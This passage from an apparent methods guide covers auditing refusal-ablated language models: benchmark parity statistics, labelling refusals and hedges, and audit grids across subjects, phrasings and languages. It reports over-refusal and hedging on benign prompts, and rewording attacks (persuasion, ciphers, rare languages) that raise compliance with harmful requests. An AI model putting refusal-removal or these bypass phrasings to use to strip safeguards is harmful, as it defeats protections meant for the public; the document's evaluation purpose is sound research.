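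Some answers differ between the original model and the edited copy for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, includes reruns of the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to count how many answers change without compression. The equivalent here is to run the original model twice. If 8% of answers differ between those two runs and 10% differ between the original and the copy, most of the differences between the original and the copy are noise.

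### Benchmark scores after refusal ablation

Three studies measured what refusal ablation does to benchmark scores, with results that range from no visible loss to a very large one.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), which predates the divergence study, tested three tools on three models with baseline scores. One searches automatically for an edit, and the other two make a single pass. The table gives the change in GSM8K score, in points.

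| Original model | Automated search | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Young reports single runs without a paired analysis, so the 95% interval for each change is roughly ±3.5 points or a little more. Only the losses of 18.81 and 4.47 points are clearly distinguishable from zero. The gain of 1.51 points is well within that interval, so it is not evidence that the edit improved the model's mathematics.

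The other seven results don't establish parity within 2 points either. The smallest change, −0.15 for Mistral-7B, has an unpaired 90% interval of about −3.4 to +3.1. A paired analysis of the same answers might have been precise enough to test for parity. If the two Mistral models' results differed on 7.7% of problems, the typical rate for GSM8K in Singh's data, the interval would shrink to about −1.4 to +1.1, within the 2-point margin.

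The Yi copy with the large loss also shows that parity results can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. It lost only 1.56 points on MMLU and 1.54 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. On MMLU alone, it would have passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. Some of the 18.81-point loss on GSM8K may not reflect weaker math ability, however. Young graded GSM8K by strictly matching the final answer, so a copy that had started to format its answers differently would lose marks for correct solutions. Reading a few dozen of the lost items would show how many were lost to formatting.

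Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found much smaller changes. They were studying whether models recognise that someone else wrote the opening of their answer. To check that refusal ablation had not damaged general ability, they measured the accuracy of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after the edit. Five scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.7 points, and Qwen3-32B's fell by 2.1.

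Nguyen and colleagues conclude that general capability was intact, but "within 2.1%" is the range of changes they observed, not a margin the test established. If the models disagreed on 14% of questions, the typical rate for MMLU in Singh's data, each 90% interval would extend about 2 points on either side of the observed change. The five small changes would then support parity within about 3 points, while for Qwen3-32B a loss of up to 4 points would be consistent with the data.

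One baseline also looks unreliable. The original Qwen3-14B scored 64.8% on these 1,000 questions but 75.6% on a separate sample of 500 in the same paper. A gap that large is very unlikely to come from chance differences in which questions were chosen. Both runs limited the model to four tokens and counted the first letter from A to D as its answer, so a small difference in how the model began its responses could have affected the score.

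The results were worse for models that reason at length before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four reasoning models on three harder benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond, and BBEH Mini (a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks). The edited model scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms. A drop of that size would reduce a score of 60% to between 42% and 57%.

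Most of these comparisons are weak on their own. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The consistency of the declines is better evidence. If each result were a coin toss, ten or more declines out of twelve would occur about 2% of the time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because each edited model accounts for three of them. The size of the average loss remains uncertain, but a general decline is more plausible than no decline.

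Part of the decline could come from unfinished answers. On a set of harmful prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the version of the edit used for the benchmarks raised the share of unfinished reasoning in all four models, for example from 0.5% to 2.7% in Qwen3-8B. Another version raised the share in GPT-OSS-20B from 2.4% to 39.9%, with some of the reasoning stuck in loops. An unfinished answer scores zero on a benchmark, so evaluators should report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones and check whether a higher token limit recovers them.

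Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with reasoning switched off, and it gained 0.7 points on MMLU. The two studies used different edits and different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But an evaluator who plans to run a hazardous test with reasoning switched on can't rely on a parity result obtained with it off.

### What a random-direction control shows

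If a refusal-ablated model scores below its original, the cause could be the loss of the refusal direction or something in the editing process. Nguyen and colleagues ran a control to help separate these explanations. They used the same kind of weight edit to suppress a random direction instead of the refusal direction, then repeated the MMLU test.

| Model | Change after refusal ablation | Change after random-direction ablation |
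|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The random edits moved MMLU by at most 0.6 points, so the procedure, including saving and reloading the model, probably did no serious damage that MMLU can detect. This also suggests that the 2.1-point loss in Qwen3-32B, if it is real, came specifically from removing the refusal direction. If the random edits had caused the same loss, the evaluators would have had reason to check their software for faults.

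A good result for the random edit doesn't show that the refusal edit is safe. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token internally as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a random direction in that space accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the squared size of any signal. The model uses the refusal direction, so removing it can disturb the model much more. A stricter control would suppress another direction that the model uses, or use a random edit that changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the refusal edit does.

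Ablating a random direction can change how a model answers questions about its own words without changing its MMLU score. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether they had meant to give their previous answer. The original Qwen3-14B said it had meant to give its own answers 41.8 percentage points more often than answers that someone else had started for it. After ablation, this difference averaged −3.1 points over ten random directions.

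### Choosing benchmarks that would reveal damage

A parity result is informative only if the benchmark would have exposed a real loss. Multiple-choice tests scored on a single letter are the least demanding kind, because the model only has to rank the right option first once, and a disturbance that leaves the ranking unchanged doesn't affect the score. For example, Nguyen and colleagues could not find a refusal direction for Gemma-3-12B that met their limit on KL divergence, and the edit they used had a KL divergence of 1.8 on harmless prompts. They concluded that the edit had removed a good deal of harmless behaviour along with refusal, yet the model's MMLU score rose by 0.1 points.

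A small drop in reliability can cause a large drop in score on longer tasks. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one slip ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 82% of such problems. If an edit lowers its reliability to 98% per step, it solves 67%, so a one-point loss per step becomes a 15-point loss on the benchmark. The effect may be smaller in practice because real models sometimes notice and correct their slips. The same reasoning applies to programming, where one wrong line can make a whole program fail.

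However, no single type of long task reliably reveals damage. GSM8K revealed the damage to Yi-1.5-9B, but the edit to Gemma-4-31B that lowered its score on the HumanEval programming test by 53 points barely changed its GSM8K score. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval cover a different weakness, since a model may solve a problem and still ignore a required format or length. A useful set of benchmarks therefore covers knowledge, extended reasoning, programming and instruction following, with most weight on the skills the hazardous test requires.

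Evaluators should require parity on each benchmark separately, because an average can hide a severe loss on one of them. The Yi copy's scores fell by an average of 7.3 points across its three benchmarks, which does not reflect the change in either its mathematics or its general knowledge score.

Saturated tests, on which the original already gets nearly everything right, can hide a loss of capability. If both models score about 98% on 1,000 questions and disagree on only ten, they will easily pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin, but most of the questions are easy enough that even a weakened copy can answer them. Benchmarks that are far too hard can also hide a loss, because a score near zero can't fall much further. The most informative questions are those that the original gets right often but not always, and evaluators can find them by sampling its answers several times before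 testing the copy.

Demanding benchmarks tend to be small, which makes small differences between models hard to detect. Miller considers a hypothetical test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question from each model, it could reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more. Ten answers per question would lower that to 7.5 points, but further sampling would help little because most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the limited number of questions. An evaluator who needs a tighter margin has to add questions from similar tests.

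Evaluators can also test the benchmark itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a design by Kaplan that combines paired comparison and margins fixed in advance with two kinds of control: a comparison of the model with itself, where any difference is noise, and a change with a known effect. For a parity check, the second control could be a copy of the original model that evaluators have damaged, for instance by storing its weights at very low precision. If the benchmark can't distinguish that copy from the original, a pass by the refusal-removed model is poor evidence that its abilities survived.

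## Detecting refusals, hedges and partial answers

To measure residual refusal, evaluators send the refusal-removed model a set of harmful test prompts and label each response as a refusal or an answer. Labelling is easy if the whole response is "I can't help with that." But refusal-removed models often produce something in between, such as a warning followed by a complete answer, or a willing-sounding answer that leaves out the important part. Labelling methods treat these responses differently, so the choice of method can change the measured refusal rate by many percentage points.

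### Four ways to label a response

A keyword count searches each response for stock phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". It takes almost no compute, so software for removing refusal uses it to compare many versions of an edit. It misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts "I can't stress this enough" as a refusal. Choosing the version with the fewest matches favours versions that avoid the listed phrases, whether or not they comply. Young cites an unreviewed practitioner report in which a keyword count found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language-model judge found more than 33.

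A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise refusals, so it can catch wording that isn't on any list of refusal phrases. But it may receive only part of the conversation. Young ran two such classifiers, both limited to 512 tokens, and one received the response without the prompt. Without the prompt, a classifier can't detect when a fluent response answers a different question from the one asked.

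A language-model judge reads the prompt and the response together. Some judges are trained for this task, such as WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, which Young used as the main judge. Others are general-purpose models prompted with written definitions of each label. A judge can tell a warning from a refusal, but not reliably. In one manual audit that Young cites, a judge overcounted refusals among answers with disclaimers around them.

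Software bugs can also cause a judge's labels to be wrong. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models respond to biology prompts, initially reported 29 of one small model's 75 responses as refusals because of such a bug. The corrected count was zero. If a judge's output is missing or unreadable, the software should record that separately instead of assigning a default label.

Human labels are the standard for testing the other methods, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree about borderline cases. Almost anyone can recognise an outright refusal, but it may take an expert to notice that a confident answer omits an essential step.

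### How much of the answer is read

A method's count depends on how much text it covers. Young collected responses of up to 512 tokens from each of the 42 main edited models to 972 harmful held-out prompts, then searched different lengths of text for the same 33 phrases.

| Text read | Refusals by keyword count | Refusals by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | 32.0% | not run |
| First 256 tokens | 36.0% | 32.1% |
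| Full response | 39.9% | 31.5% |

The keyword count rises with response length because a single listed phrase anywhere in a response marks it as a refusal, and disclaimers often appear late in long answers. WildGuard's refusal figure hardly changes with length because the classifier can label a long answer with a closing disclaimer as an answer.

A short window, by contrast, misses a response that begins to comply and then stops. WildGuard labelled 131 of the 40,824 responses as refusals only when given the full text. It labelled another 385 as refusals from the first 256 tokens but as answers from the full text, as expected when a model objects and then complies. Both numbers are small, but about half of all the responses reached the 512-token limit, and no method could have detected a refusal after that point.

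At 100 tokens, the window that the editing software uses, the keyword count of refusals was on average only 0.5 percentage points above WildGuard's count for the full responses. Young had expected it to be lower. The average difference was small because two large differences cancelled out, with the keyword count 10.4 points lower than WildGuard's among responses that ended before the limit and 11.0 points higher among those that reached it.

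The differences also cancelled out between models. The two counts differed by an average of 7.0 points per model, with the keyword count higher in 24 models and lower in 18. The difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 42. An evaluator usually audits only one refusal-removed model, so good average agreement across 42 models doesn't help much.

### Measuring agreement with κ

Two methods can report the same refusal rate and still disagree about which responses are refusals. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses that get the same label from both, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

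κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Young's figures for the full responses of the 42 edited models show how it works. The keyword count labelled 39.9% as refusals and WildGuard labelled 31.5%. They gave the same label to 71.7% of responses. If each had assigned its labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

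0.399 × 0.315 + 0.601 × 0.685 = 53.7%

of them. So κ is (0.717 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.39. On the ten original models, the two methods agreed on 91.7% of responses and κ was 0.73.

The drop probably occurs because original models tend to refuse in stock phrases, whereas edited models produce more mixed responses. Results from another set of unedited models fit this explanation. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 released models on requests for help with protein design. On a sample of 150 responses, a phrase search of the first 600 characters agreed with a panel of three judges at a κ of 0.94. The four disagreements were all hedged refusals that the search missed. A keyword count that works well on original models can therefore work badly on copies with refusal removed.

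κ is also hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same, which is the situation evaluators hope for after removing refusal. Young applied both methods to eight refusal-ablated models that other people had published. They agreed on 78.6% of responses, more than for the 42 edited models, but κ was only 0.18. WildGuard labelled just 6.4% of the responses as refusals, so two methods that mostly answered "not a refusal" would agree often by chance. The raw counts are more informative here. Of about 1,780 responses that the keyword count labelled as refusals, WildGuard gave the same label to only 306. Evaluators should therefore publish these counts alongside κ.

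### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Young also used a second language-model judge, Qwen3Guard. It agreed with WildGuard much more closely than the keyword count did, with a κ of 0.90 on the original models and 0.82 on the edited ones. Young had no human labels for these responses, so this agreement doesn't establish that the judges are more accurate than the keyword count.

Agreement between judges is strong evidence that a label is correct only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges labels 90% of responses correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of responses, and nearly 99% of those shared labels are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every response and are still wrong on 10%. Agreement alone can't distinguish good judges from judges with a shared weakness, such as treating every strongly worded warning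 as a refusal.

Judges can share errors because they were trained on similar data or rely on the same stylistic features. A judge can also share a developer or training data with the model it assesses. The Allen Institute for AI develops both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and the training data for the OLMo releases in Young's study include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. Young therefore repeated the OLMo comparison with Qwen3Guard. After direction-based edits, the newer release's refusal rate was 36.9 points higher than the older one's according to WildGuard and 32.3 points higher according to Qwen3Guard, so the main finding held with both judges. Weidener and colleagues excluded any judge that came from the same organisation as a model it would assess. This prevents a judge from favouring its own developer's models, but two judges from other organisations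 can still make the same mistake.

Comparisons with human labels suggest treating automated labels with caution. Young cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which agreement with human labels was κ = 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models trained specifically for that labelling task. WildGuard agreed less with people in that study than with Qwen3Guard in Young's, but the two studies used different responses, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models, whose responses may be unlike anything it was trained on.

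### Checking the judges by hand

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 original and refusal-ablated models with 100 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Several language models and a keyword search were used to label the responses, and two people labelled the responses to ten of the prompts. The results varied with the choice of judge. A judge that makes no mistakes on ten independent responses could still have a true error rate of 26%, so a check this small can't show that a judge is accurate, though it can reveal a very inaccurate one.

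Young recommends having people label a random sample of the responses where the methods disagree, and a smaller sample of those where they agree. Young calculates that labeling 100 disagreements would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 points, and that labeling 50 agreements would be enough to check for shared errors.

For a copy that rarely refuses, 50 agreements may be too few. Suppose two judges label 1,000 responses, and people then check a random sample from each group:

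| Judges' labels | Responses | Share that people label as refusals | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "answer" | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| One of each | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Both "refusal" | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 86 |

The estimated refusal rate is 8.6%. A fifth of those refusals come from responses that both judges labelled as answers. A sample of 50 from that group would contain no refusals about 36% of the time, and the evaluators would then estimate a rate of 6.8%. Because both judges will label most responses as answers, that group needs a larger sample than its low error rate might suggest.

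Human labellers should not see the judges' labels or know which model wrote each response. At least two should label the same responses independently, because if they often disagree, the definitions need work before anyone can grade a judge against them.

### Grading partial answers

Labeling every response as either a refusal or an answer misclassifies hedges, which are neither. After the correction, *BioRefusalAudit* found that its small model, Gemma 2 2B, refused none of the 75 prompts but hedged on all 22 that were closest to real hazards. The refusal rate on those 22 prompts is 0% if hedges count as answers and 100% if they count as refusals.

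A scheme with four grades keeps these cases apart:

- **Full refusal:** the model declines and provides nothing useful for the task.
- **Partial refusal:** the model openly declines part of the request and answers the rest.
- **Evasive or unhelpful compliance:** the model doesn't decline, but it is vague, leaves out essential parts or answers an easier question.
- **Full answer:** the model addresses everything in the request. A disclaimer doesn't change this grade, and neither does a factual mistake, since correctness needs a separate check.

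Empty, looping and cut-off responses need their own label because they are not evidence of refusal. Young's editing software counted an empty response as a refusal during its search, which would make a broken model look like one that refuses requests.

Published schemes set the boundaries between grades differently. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used four similar grades to measure unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. The table roughly matches three schemes to the grades above.

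| Grade | Sam and colleagues | Weidener and colleagues | *BioRefusalAudit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Full refusal | Direct refusal | Refuse |
| Partial refusal | Partial refusal | Partial compliance | Hedge |
| Evasive or unhelpful compliance | Compliant but unhelpful | Indirect refusal | Hedge |
| Full answer | Compliant and helpful | Compliance | Comply |

Sam and colleagues count "compliant but unhelpful" answers as acceptable, which makes sense for their purpose because the model did not refuse. In a capability test, an unhelpful answer loses marks just as a refusal does, so evaluators have to report it as a possible cause of a low score.

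The results from Weidener and colleagues show how much a single refusal rate can hide. Their dual-use prompts ask for ordinary protein-design help but involve proteins from tightly regulated pathogens or toxins. These are the responses of four of the released models, none with refusal removed:

| Model | Direct refusal | Indirect refusal | Partial compliance | Compliance | Non-responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
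| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.2% | 59.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.2% | 14.9% | 21.3% | 32.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.4% | 10.6% | 64.3% | 16.2% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek R1 gave far fewer full answers than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but it looks more forthcoming by refusal rate alone because it never refused. Nine of the 18 frontier models compared refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave only partial answers to at least a tenth of them.

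A model's refusal rate depends on which responses count as refusals. *RefusalBench* defines the rate in its methods section as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, which gives 31.0% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Its results section counts direct and indirect refusals instead, which gives 42.1%. Publishing the share of responses given each grade lets readers calculate the rate under either definition.

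More grades also give judges more ways to disagree. In Weidener and colleagues' study, all three judges chose different labels for 257 of 12,684 responses, and the rule in such cases was to keep the most restrictive label. The final label was almost always some form of refusal or non-response. Any three different labels from their scale of five include at least one that is neither full nor partial compliance, so the rule would produce this result even if the other two judges had seen an answer. The result therefore doesn't support Weidener and colleagues' conclusion that the judges disagreed about the type of refusal and not about whether the model had refused.

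A partial answer also doesn't show why it is partial. Nine models often gave partial answers, and the judges attributed only 32.4% of their 540 partial answers on dual-use prompts to safety concerns. The rest may reflect missing information, uncertainty or lack of ability. A refusal-removed model's capability score should reflect marks lost because the model hedged when it didn't know the answer, but not marks lost because it hedged out of remaining reluctance.

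### Harmless control prompts

Harmless prompts help to separate these causes, and they work best when they differ from the hazardous prompts mainly in the hazard. Weidener and colleagues wrote their prompts in sets of three that shared a design task but had different target proteins: one harmless, one borderline and one dual-use. If a model answers the harmless version fully and hedges on the dual-use version, refusal behavior is a plausible explanation, although the model may also be less capable with the dual-use protein. If it hedges on both, the hazard is probably not the cause.

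Models hedge on harmless prompts often enough to matter. In *BioRefusalAudit*, Gemma 2 2B hedged on 30% of benign biology prompts, 20% of dual-use prompts and 100% of the most hazardous prompts. Across the models in *RefusalBench*, soft refusals, which were mostly partial answers, made up 18.0% of responses to benign prompts and 13.5% of responses to dual-use prompts. The models refused more of the dual-use prompts outright, and when outright refusals are excluded, soft refusals made up roughly 23% of responses in both groups. An evaluator who looked only at the dual-use prompts might mistake all of this hedging for caution about the hazard.

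Evaluators can also use controls to find refusals that the edit caused. They give the original model and the edited copy the same harmless prompts and look for any that the original answers but the copy refuses. Such cases should be rare after refusal is removed, so a noticeable number would suggest that the edit damaged the model or changed how it interprets requests. Reading these responses individually helps, since some may be garbled text that the judge mislabelled as refusals.

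The same prompts also test the labelling method. If people confirm that the copy answered 300 harmless questions, but the keyword count labels 15 of the answers as refusals, the method has a false-alarm rate of 5% on those questions. The rate may be higher on hazardous prompts, where even full answers tend to contain more warnings.

### What a count of zero proves

Even if the audit finds no refusals, the true refusal rate may not be zero. If the model refuses a share p of all prompts of a given kind, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

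upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 prompts, this is close to 3/n.

| Prompts with no refusals | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 972 | 0.3% |

The chemistry test by Bowen and colleagues had 39 open-ended questions. If a copy refused none of 39 such prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 7.4%. For a model that gets 80% of questions right when it answers, refusals at that rate would lower the score on a larger test of the same kind by about 6 points. For the same number of prompts, a single refusal raises the upper bound considerably. If a copy refused one of 100 prompts, its true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

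The formula uses the number of prompts, and repeating a prompt is not a substitute for adding a new one. Weidener and colleagues put 15 clearly harmful prompts to each model five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the 95% interval reported for their refusal rate, 95.1% to 100%, treats the 75 responses as independent. If a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test has only 15 independent results, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 80%. Similarly, if an audit finds no refusals in five answers to each of 20 prompts, the upper bound on the refusal rate can be as high as 14%, compared with 3% for 100 different prompts.

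The bound also assumes that the labelling method finds every refusal. Young cites another unreviewed practitioner report in which a keyword count using the 33 phrases caught about 48% of refusals and a language-model judge caught 77%. If those figures hold for the copy under test, finding no refusals in 100 prompts gives an upper bound on the refusal rate of about 6% with the keyword count and about 4% with the judge.

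## Covering phrasings, subjects, languages and reasoning modes

A refusal audit supports conclusions only about prompts like the ones it used. A refusal-removed model may answer almost everything in English but still refuse in Chinese, or answer a question in plain language but refuse it in technical language. An overall refusal rate averages over these cases, so it can be low even when the model refuses much of the capability test.

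### Building an audit grid

An audit grid divides the test prompts into cells, each a combination of conditions such as one subject in one language, and gives a refusal rate for each cell. Suppose evaluators put 100 harmful prompts to a copy in each of nine cells and count these refusals:

| | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 4 | 21 |

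The copy refused 36 of the 900 prompts, or 4%. For a model that gets 80% of questions right when it answers, refusals at that rate would lower the score by about 3 points. But on a cybersecurity test in Chinese, the copy would lose about 17 points. Evaluators therefore need to report the worst cell as well as the average, and to weight the average by each cell's share of the capability test.

Testing every combination of five subjects, four phrasings, three languages and two reasoning modes takes 120 cells, or 6,000 prompts at 50 per cell. Starting from the combination that the capability test mostly uses and changing one condition at a time takes only 11 cells, but it can miss refusals that depend on two conditions together. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that the Chinese reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 politically sensitive questions in English but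 refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. An audit that tried political questions only in English, and Chinese only on other subjects, would have missed these refusals. It is safest to test every combination of subject and language and vary the other conditions one at a time.

A cell with few prompts gives only a loose limit on the refusal rate. If a model refuses none of 50 prompts in one language, its true refusal rate there could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If all nine cells had 50 prompts and no refusals, the 450 prompts together would limit the average rate to 0.7%, but the limit for any one cell would still be 5.8%. For 95% confidence in all nine limits at once, each limit would have to be 9.9%.

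Very small samples can be very misleading. In Frank's first screen, which used eight prompts per condition, Kimi-K2 appeared to censor questions sensitive to the Chinese government 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about Western countries. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points.

The worst cell can also look worse than it is, because the highest of several noisy figures tends to be too high. If the true refusal rate were 4% in all nine cells, the worst would typically show about 7 refusals in 100. A count of 21 is far more than chance would produce. Evaluators can check a suspicious cell by running new prompts in it.

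### Subjects

The mix of subjects in an audit can determine its conclusion. After the direction-based edits in Young's study, Gemma-4-31B refused 49.3 percentage points more of the malicious-code prompts than Gemma-2-27B did, but 6.8 points fewer of the prompts from public test sets. Malicious-code prompts made up 200 of the 972, so Gemma-4-31B refused about 4.7 points more overall, a figure that describes neither kind of prompt. If malicious-code prompts had made up less than 12% of the total, Gemma-2-27B would have refused more overall.

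Refusal can also survive in some subjects and almost vanish in another. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, did this on purpose. They work for a security firm and wanted a version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, that would answer cybersecurity requests but keep refusing others. On their own prompts, the original refused 100% in every subject, and the edited model's refusal rates were:

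| Subject | Refusals after the edit |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7% |
| Privacy violation | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 56% |
| Violence | 75% |
| Misinformation | 88% |
| Explicit content | 100% |

Even the cybersecurity figure held only for the prompts on which it was measured. On cybercrime prompts from public benchmarks, the edited model refused 51%, down from 88% for the original. Both figures come from a keyword count, which is unreliable on edited models, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a 44-point gap between two prompt sets on the same subject. An audit of a cybersecurity test therefore needs prompts that resemble the test's own questions, not just prompts about cybersecurity.

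Evaluators can't tell which refusals an edit removed by looking at the prompts used to make it. When Hadetskyi and colleagues applied edits based on cybersecurity prompts to 24 models, refusals fell most for misinformation, by 22.3 points on average. They fell by 15.5 points for cybercrime and 13.3 for chemical and biological prompts.

A detailed list of subjects helps evaluators notice what an audit leaves out. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts from ten existing test sets into 44 categories and found large imbalances. For example, self-harm had only about a third as many prompts as fraud. Their own benchmark has 440 prompts, 10 in each category. That is enough to show which subjects need a closer look, but not to establish that any subject is free of refusals, since seeing no refusals in 10 prompts is consistent with a true refusal rate of 26%.

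### Phrasings

Xie and colleagues also rewrote each of the 440 prompts in 20 ways, producing 8,800 more. The rewrites used different writing styles, persuasion techniques, codes and ciphers, and other languages. The table shows how much compliance changed relative to the plain English instruction, in percentage points, as a range across eight models.

| Rewrite | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Question instead of instruction | −13 to +2 |
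| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | 0 to +67 |
| Codes and ciphers (four kinds) | −68 to +16 |
| Chinese and French | −3 to +15 |
| Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi | −58 to +60 |

These were original models from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the changes may not apply to current models or to copies with refusal removed. But the results show that rewording alone can change a refusal rate substantially. The large drops need careful reading because most of the models could not decode the ciphers and wrote nonsense, which the study counts as refusal. A capability audit should label such answers as broken responses, not as refusals.

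It is hard to predict which wording a model will refuse most. Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports the opposite for some security vocabulary. In 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. Both findings come from original models, whose refusal had not been removed. Questions in a cybersecurity test are full of security terms, so an audit in everyday language could miss refusals that the test would trigger.

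The most relevant phrasings are paraphrases of the actual test items. Evaluators can write several versions of each item, or of a random sample if the test is long, and have a subject expert confirm that every version has the same meaning and difficulty. Like other audit prompts, the paraphrases must stay held out.

Results need to stay grouped by item. Suppose a test has 200 items with five wordings each, and the copy refuses 40 of the 1,000 prompts. It may have refused 8 items in every wording, or 40 items in one wording each. In the first case, rewording won't recover answers to those 8 items, which make up 4% of the test. In the second, the copy answers every item in at least four wordings, so the refusals depend on the wording.

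Paraphrases can also help estimate the score, as long as evaluators decide beforehand how to use them. One reasonable rule is to keep the score on the original wording as the main result and report a second score in which a fixed paraphrase replaces each refused item. Trying new wordings until the copy gives a correct answer would inflate the score, because the copy would get more attempts at the items it had refused than at the others.

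### Languages

In many models, refusal depends on much the same internal signal in every major language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful English prompts into 13 languages. They found the refusal direction with English prompts alone, then suppressed it while the models answered in all 14 languages. Refusals almost disappeared in the languages where the models had reliably refused before. In three models, directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Removing refusal with English prompts will therefore probably remove it in other major languages too.

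The pattern is weaker for languages with little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in three such languages. The unedited model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Suppressing the refusal direction found with English prompts raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%. But suppressing a direction found with Bashkir or Tajik prompts raised compliance in English to only 6% and 33% respectively, perhaps because the model refuses so rarely in those languages that the direction is mostly noise. For Bashkir and Tajik, a low refusal rate after an edit is also weak evidence that the edit worked, because the unedited model rarely refused.

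Hedges such as disclaimers can persist after refusals have gone. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 100 of the most disturbing passages in Swiss criminal rulings. Models translate or summarise the passages in German, French, Italian and English. Refusal ablation cut Llama-3.3-70B's refusals from 6.8% to 0% but its disclaimers only from 7.9% to 5.1%. The remaining disclaimers matter to a court that needs a faithful translation, so each cell of a test grid needs a hedge rate as well as a refusal rate.

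The languages of the source text, the instruction and the answer can each matter. Before any edit, Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. Gemma 4 added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20.2% of those into Italian. Two models were also more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the disturbing passage. Wuhrmann and colleagues measured this on the same passages, changing only the instruction, so it is their cleanest comparison. The audit has to use the same source, instruction and answer languages as the capability test.

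A judge that works well in English may not work well in other languages. Wang and colleagues translated every answer into English before judging it. This lets one judge cover all languages, but the translation may soften a hedge or introduce one. Lists of refusal phrases need a version for each language and script, because models don't always reply in the language the user chose. Wuhrmann and colleagues had three AI judges label each answer directly. The judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (κ of about 0.98) but less well on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). Nobody checked the labels against human ones.

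Fluent speakers need to label a sample in each language and assess refusals and hedges separately. Even they may disagree about hedges. When two people coded 128 Chinese answers for Frank, they agreed perfectly on refusals but only at κ = 0.40 on evasion. In a related test, AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did.

### Answers that slant instead of refusing

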